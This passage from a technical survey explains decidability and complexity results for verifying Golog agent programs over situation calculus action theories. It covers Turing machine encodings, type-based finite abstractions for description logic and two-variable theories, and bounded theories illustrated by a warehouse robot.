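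The program's unsuitable picks are enough to keep the dish dirty, even if no requests arrive after it becomes dirty. When the inner δ is replaced with the robot's program alone, which rules out such requests, the inner search again returns DirtyDish(x, y) after one round.

### What goes wrong without two-variable logic or with unrestricted picks

The restriction to a decidable logic is the easiest to justify. Suppose the program repeats a single action that changes nothing, and α is any first-order sentence about relations that never change. With no initial axioms, EF α holds in every world if and only if α is valid. A verifier that handled every such case would decide validity in first-order logic, which no algorithm can do.

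For the other two restrictions, Claßen and colleagues use Turing machines. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1 here, a head positioned at one cell, and finitely many states. Each rule applies to one state and one symbol under the head, and specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it ever reaches its halting state. If Golog programs can simulate every Turing machine, then no algorithm can decide every requirement on Golog programs either.

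Suppose the program may use unrestricted picks. Objects serve as tape cells, and every rule ρ becomes an action ρ(x, y), where x is the head's current cell and y the next one. Claßen and colleagues use a fixed relation for neighbouring cells. The variant below lets the program link the cells as it goes, which avoids having to exclude worlds where a cell has several neighbours:

| Fluent | Meaning | Effect of ρ(x, y) |
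|---|---|---|
| Head(x) | the head is on x | false for x, true for y |
| One(x) | x contains a 1 | true or false for x, as ρ prescribes |
| Next(x, y) | y is the cell to the right of x | true for x and y, if ρ moves right |
| Used(x) | x is part of the tape | true for y |
| State_q | the machine is in state q | true for the new state, false for the others |

At the start, only the object c0 is in use, the head is on it, there are no links, and every cell contains 0. For a rule that applies in state q to a 1 and moves right, the program contains the branch

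```
πx, y. ( State_q ∧ Head(x) ∧ One(x)
         ∧ (Next(x, y) ∨ (¬Used(y) ∧ ¬∃y. Next(x, y))) )? ;
       ρ(x, y)
```

If there is already a cell to the right, the program must pick it. Otherwise it picks any unused object, which becomes the new cell. For a left move, the second line of the test is Next(y, x), and one can assume that the machine never moves left from c0. The whole program loops forever, choosing among these branches and one more that waits once the machine has halted.

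Suppose the first rule writes a 1 and moves right. The program picks c0 for x and an unused object, say o7, for y. Afterwards c0 contains a 1, o7 is the cell to its right, and the head is on o7. Any other unused object would work too. Since there are infinitely many objects, the tape never runs out, and EF State_halt holds if and only if the machine halts.

All effects in the table are context-free and local, and all tests are in two-variable logic. Even with these restrictions, the unrestricted pick is enough to make verification undecidable. If the program had to choose from a fixed list, the tape would have a fixed length and the machine would have only finitely many configurations.

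### Ground actions whose effects spread

In the second encoding, every rule is an action without arguments. The program can no longer pick the next cell, so the successor state axiom has to find it. This requires a tape that exists from the start. Zarrieß and Claßen describe one in C2 with three axioms:

```
∀x. ∃=1 y. Adj(x, y)                    every cell has exactly one right neighbour
∀x. (x ≠ 0 ⊃ ∃=1 y. Adj(y, x))          every cell but 0 has exactly one left neighbour
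∀x. ¬Adj(x, 0)                          0 has no left neighbour
```

Starting from the object 0, one can follow the links forever without meeting the same cell twice. The head then moves according to the axiom

```
Head(x, do(a, s)) ≡
      (MovesRight(a) ∧ ∃y. (Head(y, s) ∧ Adj(y, x)))
    ∨ (MovesLeft(a) ∧ ∃y. (Head(y, s) ∧ Adj(x, y)))
    ∨ (a = wait ∧ Head(x, s))
```

where MovesRight(a) abbreviates the statement that a is one of the rules that move right, and MovesLeft(a) is analogous. Writing a symbol changes One(x) for the cell x where Head(x) is true. The tests need no picks, since ∃x. (Head(x) ∧ One(x)) expresses that the head reads a 1. Again, EF State_halt holds exactly if the machine halts.

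Claßen and colleagues use two-variable logic without counting, which cannot guarantee that a cell has only one neighbour. They therefore add fluents for the visited cells and for the rightmost of them, and use these to control which cells the head can enter.

Zarrieß and Claßen use their chain to simulate a simpler device, a machine with two counters. Its instructions add or subtract 1, test whether a counter is zero, jump or halt, which is enough to imitate any Turing machine. Each counter is a fluent true of one object in the chain, and that object's distance from 0 is the counter's value. Adding 1 makes the fluent true of the object's right-hand neighbour instead.

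They trace the undecidability to an effect condition in which a fluent depends on itself inside a quantifier, because the counter's new position is the neighbour of the object y that held the old position. The axiom for step has the same form.

The initial axioms describe only the starting state, so a modeller may also want to state general laws that hold in every situation, such as "every server is a machine". *On the Undecidability of the Situation Calculus Extended with Description Logic Ontologies* (2015) shows that adding such laws to an action theory makes even its consistency undecidable. This holds for the simplest description logics and action theories, although most description logics are decidable on their own.

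### What undecidability means for a particular robot

When verification is undecidable for a class of programs, no single algorithm can end with the right answer for every program in the class, though particular programs may still be easy to verify. Zarrieß points out that ordinary programming languages have the same limitation, since by Rice's theorem every non-trivial question about what a program computes is undecidable. One can either use correct methods that may not end, or restrict the language.

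The coffee robot example shows that the unrestricted search is worth trying. The robot's program may pick any of infinitely many people, yet the search for a run without selections ended after five rounds. A modeller whose program falls outside the restrictions can start the search and set a time limit.

When the search does not end, another method may succeed. For loop step, one can ask whether the initial axioms are consistent with a set P that contains everything reached so far, contains every object to which an edge leads from a member, and does not contain c:

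```
∀x. (Reached(x) ⊃ P(x))
∀x, y. (P(x) ∧ Edge(x, y) ⊃ P(y))
¬P(c)
```

If they are consistent, then in some world the program never reaches c; otherwise it reaches c in every world. These formulas use only two variables, so the check always ends if the initial axioms are in two-variable logic, even though the search never does. P serves as an invariant, as in a proof by hand.

If the logic is decidable and all actions are ground, the search is sure to find any violation of a safety requirement. But the search may run forever if the robot is safe, and no other method can fix this in general. A method that confirmed every true safety requirement could run alongside the search, and together they would decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

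Requirements that something happens infinitely often lack even this guarantee. No method can confirm every case in which a Turing machine enters a given state infinitely often, or every case in which it does not.

A modeller who needs a guaranteed answer can check whether the axioms and the program meet the restrictions by reading them. If the program doesn't, the modeller can often rewrite it, for instance by replacing each pick with a choice from a list. The proof then covers any number of unnamed dishes that are dirty at the start, but the robot and its environment can only act on the dishes in the list. Bounded action theories avoid this limitation by keeping the unrestricted pick and instead limiting how many objects the fluents hold of at any one time.

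## Building a finite abstraction: description logics and two-variable theories

The backward search has one procedure for each of three temporal patterns, but none of these procedures covers a requirement with a fairness assumption, such as A (GF RobotActed ⊃ GF ¬DirtyDish(d1, r1)). Ordinary model checkers can handle all of CTL\*, but they need a finite transition system. The second way to guarantee an answer is therefore to build a finite abstraction, a finite system that satisfies the same requirements as the program's infinite one, and run a model checker on it.

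The abstraction has to merge infinitely many states into finitely many groups, and two states may share a group only if they satisfy the same requirements. If all actions are ground, only finitely many remaining programs can occur, so this part of a state needs no merging. The initial axioms are harder to handle because they usually allow infinitely many different worlds. Researchers first solved this problem for action theories based on description logics.

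### Knowledge bases and actions in a description logic

A description logic is a restricted form of first-order logic for classes of objects, known as concepts, and two-place relations, known as roles. The basic logic ALC builds concepts as follows:

| Concept | Objects in it |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | all objects |
| ¬C | all objects outside C |
| C ⊓ D | objects in both C and D |
| C ⊔ D | objects in C or D |
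| ∃r.C | objects with an r-link to some object in C |
| ∀r.C | objects whose r-links all lead to objects in C |

A knowledge base has two parts. The TBox contains general laws, and the ABox contains facts about named objects:

```
TBox:   ∃holds.⊤ ⊑ Room      whatever holds something is a room
ABox:   holds(r1, d1)        r1 holds d1
        Dirty(d1)            d1 is dirty
```

It follows that r1 is a room and that it holds something dirty, written (∃holds.Dirty)(r1). The knowledge base leaves open whether r1 holds other dirty things. In first-order notation, ∃holds.Dirty is the formula ∃y. (holds(x, y) ∧ Dirty(y)). Nested concepts can reuse the same two variables, so ALC is part of two-variable logic. An algorithm can therefore always decide whether a knowledge base is consistent.

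Actions in this setting have only local effects, meaning that each action has a list of facts about named objects that it makes true or false. Each effect may depend on a condition. For example, wash(d1) makes Dirty(d1) false.

### From automata to programs with tests

Baader, Liu and ul Mehdi took the first step towards verification in *Verifying properties of infinite sequences of description logic actions* (2010). They replaced the program with a Büchi automaton, a finite graph with actions on its edges and some nodes marked as accepting. The automaton accepts an infinite sequence of actions if some path labelled with that sequence visits accepting nodes infinitely often. They wrote requirements in a version of ALC-LTL, which is LTL with description logic statements in place of propositions. For example, GF ¬(∃holds.Dirty)(r1) means that r1 holds nothing dirty at infinitely many points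 in the sequence.

If the automaton accepts every sequence of actions that the program can perform, a requirement that holds on all accepted sequences also holds on all runs of the program. The converse fails, because the automaton may accept further sequences. Take the program

```
loop:
   if (∃holds.Dirty)(r1) then wash(d1) else wait
```

With the knowledge base above, the program's first action is always wash(d1), so d1 eventually becomes clean. An automaton that leaves out the test also accepts the sequence in which the robot waits forever and d1 stays dirty, so the check reports a violation that cannot occur in any run of the program.

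In *Verification of Golog Programs over Description Logic Actions*, Baader and Zarrieß (2013) work with the Golog program itself. Their programs may contain tests, and therefore while-loops and conditionals. A test and the action after it form a single step, so no other process can act between them.

Baader and Zarrieß must also handle laws in the TBox, which should hold in every state. An action that makes holds(d2, d1) true would violate the law above unless d2 is a room. This is the ramification problem, where the direct effects of an action may require indirect ones. Baader and Zarrieß admit only actions that never lead from a state where the laws hold to one where they fail. The modeller can ensure this by adding the missing effects, which in this example means making d2 a room.

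To merge worlds, one might record which relevant statements are true in each and treat worlds with the same record as equal. Baader and Zarrieß call such a record a static type and show that it is not enough. For the washing program, consider two worlds:

- In the first, d1 is the only dirty thing in r1.
- In the second, r1 also holds another dirty thing, for which the knowledge base has no name.

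The two worlds assign the same truth values to holds(r1, d1), Dirty(d1) and (∃holds.Dirty)(r1). In the first world, r1 holds nothing dirty after wash(d1), and the robot waits from then on. In the second world, the robot keeps washing d1 forever.

Their solution is the dynamic type, which also records which statements would be true after every possible combination of changes to named facts. If Dirty(d1) became false, (∃holds.Dirty)(r1) would be false in one world and true in the other, so the two worlds have different dynamic types. Since the actions can change only finitely many named facts, there are finitely many combinations and finitely many dynamic types. Together with the remaining programs, these types form a finite transition system. As in ordinary LTL model checking, one translates the negated requirement into a Büchi automaton, combines it with this system and searches for an accepted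 run, which would violate the requirement.

Baader and Zarrieß carry this out for ALCO, which extends ALC with concepts {a} that contain exactly one named object. Deciding whether an ALCO knowledge base is consistent takes polynomial space if the TBox is empty or acyclic (containing only definitions that do not refer to each other in a circle), and exponential time if the TBox is general. To check whether a given set of answers is a dynamic type, the method builds a knowledge base with a separate copy of the vocabulary for each of the exponentially many combinations of changes. This raises the complexity by one exponential, so verification takes at most exponential space (ExpSpace) for an empty or acyclic TBox and doubly exponential time (2ExpTime) for a general one. Zarrieß and Claßen, in *Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs over Description Logic Actions*, apply description logic actions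 to programs that test the agent's knowledge.

### Sorting worlds into types

Zarrieß and Claßen's *Verifying CTL∗ Properties of GOLOG Programs over Local-Effect Actions* extends the idea from description logics to action theories in C2, and from LTL to CTL\*. The method requires local effects and ground actions. The dish robot meets these conditions if it chooses from two dishes and two rooms, and its abstraction takes six steps.

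1. **Collect the relevant sentences.** These are the program's tests, the preconditions of its actions, the conditions under which effects occur, the facts that actions can make false, and the sentences in the requirement. The dish program has three tests: whether anything is on the robot, whether anything is dirty in r1, and the same for r2. Its actions can make six facts false, namely OnRobot for each dish and DirtyDish for each dish in each room. That gives nine sentences, apart from those in the requirement. Every negation also counts as relevant.

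2. **Collect the accumulated effects.** If d1 is dirty in r1, the action load(d1, r1) has the effects {OnRobot(d1), ¬DirtyDish(d1, r1)}. If a sequence of actions has had the effects E, and the next action has the effects E′, one removes from E whatever E′ contradicts and then adds E′. For example, requesting d1 and then loading it has the same accumulated effects as loading it. Any sequence leaves each of the six facts true, false or as it was at the start, so there are at most 3⁶ = 729 sets of accumulated effects.

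3. **Regress through a set of effects.** To find out whether a sentence holds after the effects E, one replaces every fluent F(v) in it by

```
(F(v) ∧ v ≠ c for every ¬F(c) in E)  ∨  (v = c for some F(c) in E)
```

For example, regressing ∃x. DirtyDish(x, r1) through {¬DirtyDish(d1, r1)} gives ∃x. (DirtyDish(x, r1) ∧ x ≠ d1), which is also a sentence of C2.

4. **Sort the worlds into types.** The type of a world is the set of all pairs (α, E) such that α is a relevant sentence that would hold after the effects E. The nine sentences and 729 sets of effects give 6,561 yes-or-no questions about a world. A set of answers is a type only if it is consistent with the initial axioms, which an algorithm for C2 can decide.

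5. **Build the quotient.** A state of the finite system consists of a type, a set of accumulated effects and a remaining program. The type determines which tests and preconditions hold after those effects, and therefore which actions can come next and what they change. An action updates the effects and the remaining program. The type stays the same for the whole run, because it describes the initial world.

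6. **Check the requirement.** One replaces every relevant sentence by a proposition and runs a model checker for CTL\*.

The 6,561 questions have 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible sets of answers, but almost all are inconsistent. For the dish robot, the answers depend on the initial values of the six facts and on three other questions: whether anything other than d1 and d2 is dirty in r1, dirty in r2, or on the robot. This leaves at most 2⁹ = 512 types. If the office is clean and the tray is empty at the start, there is only one type. The program can be between actions at three points: the top of its loop, r1 and r2. A single type therefore gives at most 3 · 729 = 2,187 states.

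Two states with the same type, accumulated effects and remaining program agree on every relevant sentence. They also allow the same actions, and each action leads from both to states that again agree in all three respects. This relation between states is a bisimulation, so any run from one state has a matching run from the other, and CTL\* formulas over the relevant sentences have the same truth value in both.

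We can now check the fairness requirement from the start of this section by searching a finite graph. The requirement uses the extra fluent RobotActed, which adds a seventh fact. Suppose the office is clean at first and somebody reports d1 in r1. The robot then goes to r2, finds nothing to load and returns to the kitchen. The accumulated effects are {DirtyDish(d1, r1), RobotActed}, and another trip to r2 leaves them unchanged. The graph therefore contains a cycle of two states, one in r2 and one in the kitchen, in which the robot keeps acting and d1 stays dirty. The model checker can report this cycle as a violation.

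### A complete example with two types

Zarrieß and Claßen list the types for a program whose only action is remove(b), which takes the object b off a table. The action is possible if b is on the table, and the only initial axiom is OnTable(b). The relevant sentences are OnTable(b), ∃x. OnTable(x) and their negations. The construction considers three sets of effects: the empty set, {OnTable(b)} and {¬OnTable(b)}. The program never produces {OnTable(b)}, but the definition of a type includes it.

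| After the effects | Sentence | If only b is on the table | If something else is there too |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | OnTable(b) | true | true |
| none | ∃x. OnTable(x) | true | true |
| {OnTable(b)} | OnTable(b) | true | true |
| {OnTable(b)} | ∃x. OnTable(x) | true | true |
| {¬OnTable(b)} | OnTable(b) | false | false |
| {¬OnTable(b)} | ∃x. OnTable(x) | false | true |

The last two columns are the two types. Infinitely many worlds belong to the second type because any number of other objects may be on the table, but the differences between these worlds do not affect the program or the two sentences.

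The quotient has one short chain of states for each type. Each chain starts in a state where nothing has happened yet, and the action remove(b) leads to a state with the effects {¬OnTable(b)} and no remaining program. After that, the artificial action for finished programs repeats forever. The requirement that the table eventually becomes empty, AF ¬∃x. OnTable(x), is true on the first chain and false on the second. Since the initial axiom allows both types, the requirement does not follow from the theory. The modeller can see from the failing type that the theory would also have to state that nothing else is on the table.

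### The cost of the construction

To verify a requirement, the method searches for a type from which the requirement's negation holds. Zarrieß and Claßen show that this search is in 2-NExpTime, so a nondeterministic procedure can guess a candidate type and check it in at most doubly exponential time. The check takes most of that time. There can be exponentially many sets of effects, so the sentences that must be consistent form an exponentially large theory, and checking consistency in C2 already takes nondeterministic exponential time in the size of the theory.

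Concurrency adds less, only a single exponential. If n single actions run concurrently, any subset of them may still be left to do, which gives 2ⁿ remaining programs. Without concurrency, the number of remaining programs is polynomial.

Koopmann and Zarrieß prove in *On the Complexity of Verifying Timed Golog Programs over Description Logic Actions* that no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. In the names of the logics that extend ALC, O stands for concepts with a single named object, I for using roles in reverse, and Q for counting.

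| Logic | Is a knowledge base consistent? | Does a program meet its requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| ELO⊥ | polynomial time | 2ExpTime |
| ALCO, ALCIO, ALCQO | ExpTime | 2ExpTime |
| ALCQIO | NExpTime | coN2ExpTime |

The "co" in the last entry means that the guess-and-check procedure finds violations, as it does for C2. All entries are tight bounds. ALCQIO is a fragment of C2, so the bound for C2 is tight too.

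The lower bounds come from a short way of writing exponentially many laws. A law may contain variables that stand for any of the named objects, so with 10 variables and 10 names it abbreviates 10¹⁰ ordinary laws. Koopmann and Zarrieß write a program that assigns some name to each variable in turn, which takes only 100 different actions plus one that marks the end. The requirement that the law hold whenever the assignment is complete applies to all runs, so it covers all 10¹⁰ cases. The program has no loops, tests or conditional effects, so excluding these features does not lower the worst-case complexity.

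Using the weaker logic ELO⊥ does not make verification easier either. ELO⊥ has no negation or disjunction, and checking its knowledge bases is easy, but the program and the requirement can together simulate negation, which makes verification as hard as for ALCO. These proofs use general laws inside the requirement. Baader and Zarrieß allow only facts about named objects there, so the proofs do not conflict with their exponential-space upper bound for an empty or acyclic TBox.

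### Actions that change unnamed objects

Dropping a box with fragile things inside has a non-local effect, which Zarrieß writes as

```
Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡
      ∃y. (a = drop(y) ∧ (x = y ∨ (In(x, y, s) ∧ Fragile(x, s))))
    ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))
```

The action names the box, but it may break any number of other objects, and the theory need not have names for them. In 2016 Zarrieß and Claßen extended the construction to many such theories. They divide each effect's condition into two parts. The effect descriptor specifies which objects change. The context condition specifies whether the effect occurs, and does not mention the objects that change.

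Their example is the virtual machine vm that a program moves between the servers s1 and s2. Hosts(s, y) means that server s hosts y, which may be a virtual machine or a process, and Runs(v, x) means that process x runs on the virtual machine v. The actions have these effects:

| Action | Change | Effect descriptor | Context condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migr(v, s, s′) | Avail(x) becomes true | Runs(v, x) | ¬Ovl(s′) |
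| Migr(v, s, s′) | Hosts(s′, y) becomes true, Hosts(s, y) false | Runs(v, y) ∨ y = v | ¬Ovl(s′) |
| Att(s) | Avail(x) becomes false | Hosts(s, x) ∧ Proc(x) | s hosts malware |
| Att(s) | Ovl(x) becomes true | x = s | s hosts malware |
| Repair(s) | Avail(x) becomes true | Hosts(s, x) ∧ Proc(x) | none |
| Repair(s) | Ovl(x) becomes false | x = s | none |

If s2 is not overloaded, Migr(vm, s1, s2) makes every process on vm available, however many there are.

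The fluent dependency graph has a node for each fluent. An edge leads from F to F′ if F′ occurs in an effect descriptor for F. In this example the edges are

```
Avail → Hosts        Avail → Runs
Avail → Proc         Hosts → Runs
```

A theory is acyclic if its graph contains no cycle. The example theory is acyclic, and its longest path, from Avail through Hosts to Runs, has two edges, so it has depth 2. Context conditions add no edges to the graph. If they did, the example would contain a cycle, because whether a migration changes Hosts depends on Ovl, and whether an attack changes Ovl depends on Hosts. They can be left out because, once the actions are ground, a context condition is a sentence without free variables. It only determines whether an effect occurs, and the type already specifies whether the condition holds.

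The accumulated effects are no longer sets of named facts, since an action may change infinitely many. Each effect is now a fluent together with a formula that describes, in terms of the initial state, the objects for which the fluent becomes true or false. Suppose the program performs Migr(vm, s1, s2) and then Repair(s2). The repair makes Avail true for all processes on s2, but the migration has changed which processes these are. Regressing Hosts(s2, x) ∧ Proc(x) through the migration gives

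```
(Hosts(s2, x) ∨ Runs(vm, x) ∨ x = vm) ∧ Proc(x)
```

The repair therefore reaches all processes that were on s2 or on vm at the start.

Only finitely many such formulas can arise. The effect descriptors for a fluent of depth 0 mention no fluents, so regression leaves them unchanged, and there are finitely many of them. The descriptors for a fluent of depth 1 mention only fluents of depth 0, so regressing them through the finitely many possible sets of effects gives finitely many formulas. The same argument applies to each greater depth, up to the depth of the theory. With finitely many effects there are finitely many types, and the rest of the construction works as before. Verifying CTL\* requirements is therefore decidable for acyclic theories in C2 with ground actions. The number of possible effects can grow at least exponentially from one depth to the next, and the 2016 theorem gives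 no bound on the running time.

The argument fails for the action step, which spreads Reached along the edges of a network. Its effect descriptor is ∃y. (Reached(y) ∧ Edge(y, x)), so Reached depends on itself and there is no level to start from.

Zarrieß and Claßen call a theory flat if its effect descriptors contain no quantifiers, and prove that verification is decidable for flat theories too, even if fluents depend on each other cyclically. Suppose a robot can empty box b1 into box b2. The action makes In(x, b2) true for every x with In(x, b1), so In depends on itself. But however often the robot empties one box into another, each box contains exactly what was initially in some selection of the boxes, and a fixed list of boxes has only finitely many selections. In general, there are only finitely many quantifier-free formulas, up to logical equivalence, with two variables, a finite list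 of names and finitely many fluents.

Neither the flat nor the acyclic class contains the other. A theory in which boxes can be emptied into each other is flat but not acyclic. An action that stops all processes on all virtual machines of server s1 has the descriptor ∃y. (Hosts(s1, y) ∧ Runs(y, x)), which an acyclic theory may contain but a flat one may not. Both classes include all local-effect theories, and the earlier server example belongs to both. A modeller can check membership in either class by inspecting the axioms. If a theory has a cycle that passes through a quantifier, as with step, the guarantee no longer holds.

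Both classes still require ground actions, so a program can move all the processes on vm at once but cannot pick one unnamed process and restart it.

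## Bounded theories: infinitely many objects, few at a time

If every action is ground, a program can act only on objects from a fixed list. This does not suit a warehouse, where new items keep arriving and nobody can list them in advance. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2012), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories and Decidable Verification*, found a different restriction that also guarantees an answer. Actions may involve any of infinitely many objects, but each fluent may hold of only a limited number of them at a time.

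An action theory is bounded by b if every fluent holds of fewer than b tuples of objects in every situation reachable through possible actions. The tuples can differ from one situation to the next, so an endless run may still involve infinitely many objects.

### A warehouse where new items keep arriving

The example in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* is a warehouse with a dock and k shelves. Items arrive at the dock and leave from it, and a robot can move them between places. At(x, l, s) means that item x is at place l, and IsLoc is a fixed relation that holds of the dock and the shelves. Each place has room for one item, and Free(l, s) abbreviates the condition that l is an empty place:

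```
Free(l, s)  =  IsLoc(l) ∧ ¬∃y. At(y, l, s)

Poss(arrive(x), s)       ≡  Free(Dock, s) ∧ ¬IsLoc(x) ∧ ¬∃l. At(x, l, s)
Poss(move(x, l, l′), s)  ≡  Free(l′, s) ∧ At(x, l, s)
Poss(ship(x), s)         ≡  At(x, Dock, s)

At(x, l, do(a, s)) ≡
      (a = arrive(x) ∧ l = Dock) ∨ ∃l′. a = move(x, l′, l)
    ∨ (At(x, l, s) ∧ a ≠ ship(x) ∧ ¬∃l′. a = move(x, l, l′))
```

The warehouse starts empty, and At and IsLoc each hold of at most k + 1 tuples at any time, however many items pass through. The article's definition requires strictly fewer than b tuples, so the theory is bounded by k + 2, not k + 1 as the article states. The article also omits the condition ¬IsLoc(x), without which the dock could arrive at itself.

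The coffee robot without movement is bounded too, if one writes the queue as a relation between its k places and the people in them. The version with movement is unbounded because its fluent hasCoffee, once true of a person, stays true, so it holds of one more person each time the robot serves somebody new. The Turing machine program with unrestricted picks is also unbounded, because the fluent Used grows with the tape.

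### Why finitely many patterns are enough

Suppose item o1 is on the dock and the only shelf is empty. If o7 were on the dock instead, the robot would have the same options. Two states are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of objects turns one into the other and leaves the objects named in the axioms, such as Dock, unchanged. The states isomorphic to a given state form its isomorphism type. A bounded theory has finitely many types because a limited number of tuples can share objects in finitely many patterns. In the warehouse, each place is either empty or occupied, so ten shelves and a dock give 2¹¹ = 2,048 types.

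Isomorphic states satisfy the same first-order sentences. Preconditions and successor state axioms are first-order formulas, so isomorphic states also allow the same actions, up to renaming, and corresponding actions lead to isomorphic states.

Verification must also handle the infinitely many objects outside the warehouse. An object is live if some fluent holds of it or it appears by name in the axioms. Any two objects that are not live satisfy the same formulas, so any condition can be evaluated using only the live objects. For example, "some object is not in the warehouse" is always true, because there are infinitely many objects and only a few are inside.

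An action can make only its own arguments live. If it made a fluent true of some other object that was not live before, the fluent would also become true of infinitely many others, because the axioms do not distinguish them from that object, and the theory would not be bounded. So from each state, it is enough to try actions on the live objects and a few new ones.

### Building the finite system

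The algorithm in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* starts from the initial state and builds the system step by step:

1. Take a state q that is still unprocessed.
2. Choose N objects that are not live in q, where N is the largest number of arguments of any action. Reuse objects from other states where possible.
3. Try every action whose arguments are live in q or among these N objects. For each possible action, compute the next state from the successor state axioms.
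4. If some renaming turns the next state into an existing one and leaves every live object of q unchanged, draw an edge to the existing state. Otherwise add the next state to the system.
5. Repeat until no unprocessed state remains.

For a warehouse with one shelf, this gives four states:

| State | Dock | Shelf | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | empty | an item arrives (to state 2) |
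| 2 | o1 | empty | ship o1 (to 1), or move o1 to the shelf (to 3) |
| 3 | empty | o1 | another item arrives (to 4), or move o1 to the dock (to 2) |
| 4 | o2 | o1 | ship o2 (to 3) |

In state 1 any of infinitely many items can arrive, and a single edge represents all these actions. The table can be used to answer questions about runs of any length. For instance, the robot can always clear the shelf within two actions, because in state 4 it can ship o2 and then move o1 to the dock. But an item may never leave the warehouse, because states 3 and 4 form a cycle in which o1 stays on the shelf while other items come and go. The other item is always labelled o2 in the graph, but the cycle also represents runs in which each arrival is a new item.

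The condition on the renaming in step 4 matters when there are two shelves. Suppose o1 is on the dock, o2 is on shelf 1, and the robot moves o1 to shelf 2. The result is isomorphic to a state with o1 on shelf 1 and o2 on shelf 2. If the algorithm drew an edge to that state, the two items would appear to change places, and the algorithm could give the wrong answer for a requirement about one particular item. The condition forbids this renaming because it exchanges o1 and o2, which were both live before the move, so the algorithm adds a new state.

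Reusing objects in step 2 keeps the system finite. Its states together contain at most 2b′ + N objects, where b′ is the largest number of objects that can be live at once. This number is b times the total number of arguments of all fluents, plus the number of objects named in the axioms. With one shelf, b = 3 and b′ = 3 · 3 + 2 = 11, so the limit is 2 · 11 + 3 = 25 objects. The system in the table needs only four objects, two places and two items.

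### Decidability and cost

The finite system satisfies the same first-order μ-calculus formulas as the infinite one, including those in which a variable keeps its value while the object stays live. Verification of bounded theories is therefore decidable. In the 2012 version, De Giacomo and colleagues proved this only for formulas in which no variable keeps its value from one situation to the next.

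The initial axioms may be incomplete, as long as every initial state they allow is within the bound. The algorithm then lists all initial states that b′ objects can form, keeps those that satisfy the axioms, and builds a finite system for each. If the axioms left open which places in the one-shelf warehouse are occupied, the algorithm would have to consider four initial states.

For a completely specified initial state, verification takes time exponential in b, provided that the number of arguments per fluent has a fixed limit and the theory itself is not much larger than its states. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The proof simulates alternating Turing machines with a tape of limited length. In some of its states, such a machine accepts if every next step leads to acceptance. In others, one such step is enough. The μ-calculus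 can express this directly:

```
μZ. Accept ∨ (All ∧ [−]Z) ∨ (Some ∧ ⟨−⟩Z)
```

The tape has a fixed number of cells, so the theory is bounded, and these machines can solve every problem in EXPTIME.

Verification is also decidable for the more liberal versions of the μ-calculus that Calvanese and colleagues compared. Restricting the logic to live objects still has an advantage, because the same finite system works for every formula. Without this restriction, a formula could express that n + 1 different items can be on the dock one after another. This is true of the warehouse for every n but false in a system with only n items, so the finite system would have to grow with the number of variables in the formula.

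### Making a theory bounded

If a theory's initial state respects the bound, the modeller can make the theory bounded by blocking actions that would exceed it. To do this, the modeller adds to each precondition that the next state must stay within the bound, which regression turns into a condition on the current state. But blocking can create deadlocks. Suppose the dish robot's pick contains the test DirtyDish(x, y)? and ranges over all dishes and rooms, with b = 6, so that the tray holds at most five dishes. The robot loads five dishes in r1, and then somebody reports a sixth there. The robot cannot load the sixth dish because the tray is full, cannot leave the loop because a dish in the room is still dirty, and unloads only in the kitchen. Checking the requirement AG EF RobotActed reveals this error, and the programmer can repair it by ending the loop when the tray is full.

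Blocking also restricts the environment. With b = 6, nobody can report a dish while five dishes are waiting. Unlike the tray limit, which describes the robot, the limit on reports is an assumption about people, and a proof does not apply to an office where they exceed this limit.

A theory also remains bounded if no action adds more tuples to a fluent than it removes. For example, in a menu of favourite websites with a fixed number of positions, each new entry replaces an old one. The blocks world meets the condition if the table is treated as an object and On(x, y) is the only fluent, because moving a block removes one pair and adds another. A separate fluent OnTable would violate the condition, because putting a block on the table adds a tuple to OnTable without removing one. No algorithm can decide in general whether a theory meets this condition, but it is easy to see in such examples.

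The modeller can also let facts expire by replacing a fluent F with levels F₀ to F_ℓ. An action that makes F true of a tuple puts the tuple on level ℓ. Every later action moves the tuple down one level, unless the action renews or deletes the fact, and after level 0 the tuple disappears. If each action adds fewer than b tuples, each level stays within the bound. Expiry suits hasCoffee, since people finish their coffee. With ℓ = 20, a person has coffee for 20 further actions, so at most 21 people have it at once.

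For other facts, expiry changes what the fluent means. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* describes a cleaning robot that forgets after some time that a room is clean, even if nobody has used the room. The fluent then records what the robot remembers, so a requirement about it no longer concerns the room itself. The next section covers programs with sensing, which bound the agent's beliefs explicitly.

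### Checking a proposed bound, and searching for one

One can check automatically whether a theory is bounded by a given b, provided the initial state respects the bound. One cannot build the finite system for the theory directly, because the construction relies on the bound. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* therefore modifies the theory so that no further action is possible once some action would exceed b. The modified theory is bounded by construction and behaves like the original up to that point. One then verifies on the modified theory that, in every reachable state, all actions possible in the original theory stay within the bound. If they do, the original theory is bounded by b; otherwise, there is a path to a state in which an action exceeds the bound.

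It is undecidable whether arbitrary first-order axioms limit the initial state to b tuples, but the answer is often obvious. For example, the warehouse starts empty. The initial axioms of the dish example allow infinitely many dirty dishes, so the modeller would have to add a limit.

Finding out whether a theory has any bound at all is harder. Testing b = 1, 2, 3 and so on ends if a bound exists but otherwise continues forever. Calvanese and Montali (2017), in *Integrated Modeling and Verification of Processes and Data*, also report that, for processes that update a database, the problem is decidable for a given bound but undecidable for an unknown one.

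No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary action theory has a bound, because such an algorithm would also decide whether any given Turing machine halts. The argument modifies the earlier encoding of Turing machines by moving the program's tests into the preconditions of the actions and making the machine also mark a new cell at every step. The theory is then bounded if the machine halts, since it has used only finitely many cells, but if the machine never halts, the number of marked cells grows without limit.

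### Keeping picked values out of the program

A bound on the theory does not limit the number of remaining programs, because these contain the names of picked objects, such as the person whom the coffee robot has selected. In their 2016 work on ConGolog, De Giacomo and colleagues solve this by storing picked values separately. A configuration now has three parts:

- the remaining program, in which picked variables stay variables
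- a variable environment, which has one slot for the current value of each pick variable
- the current situation

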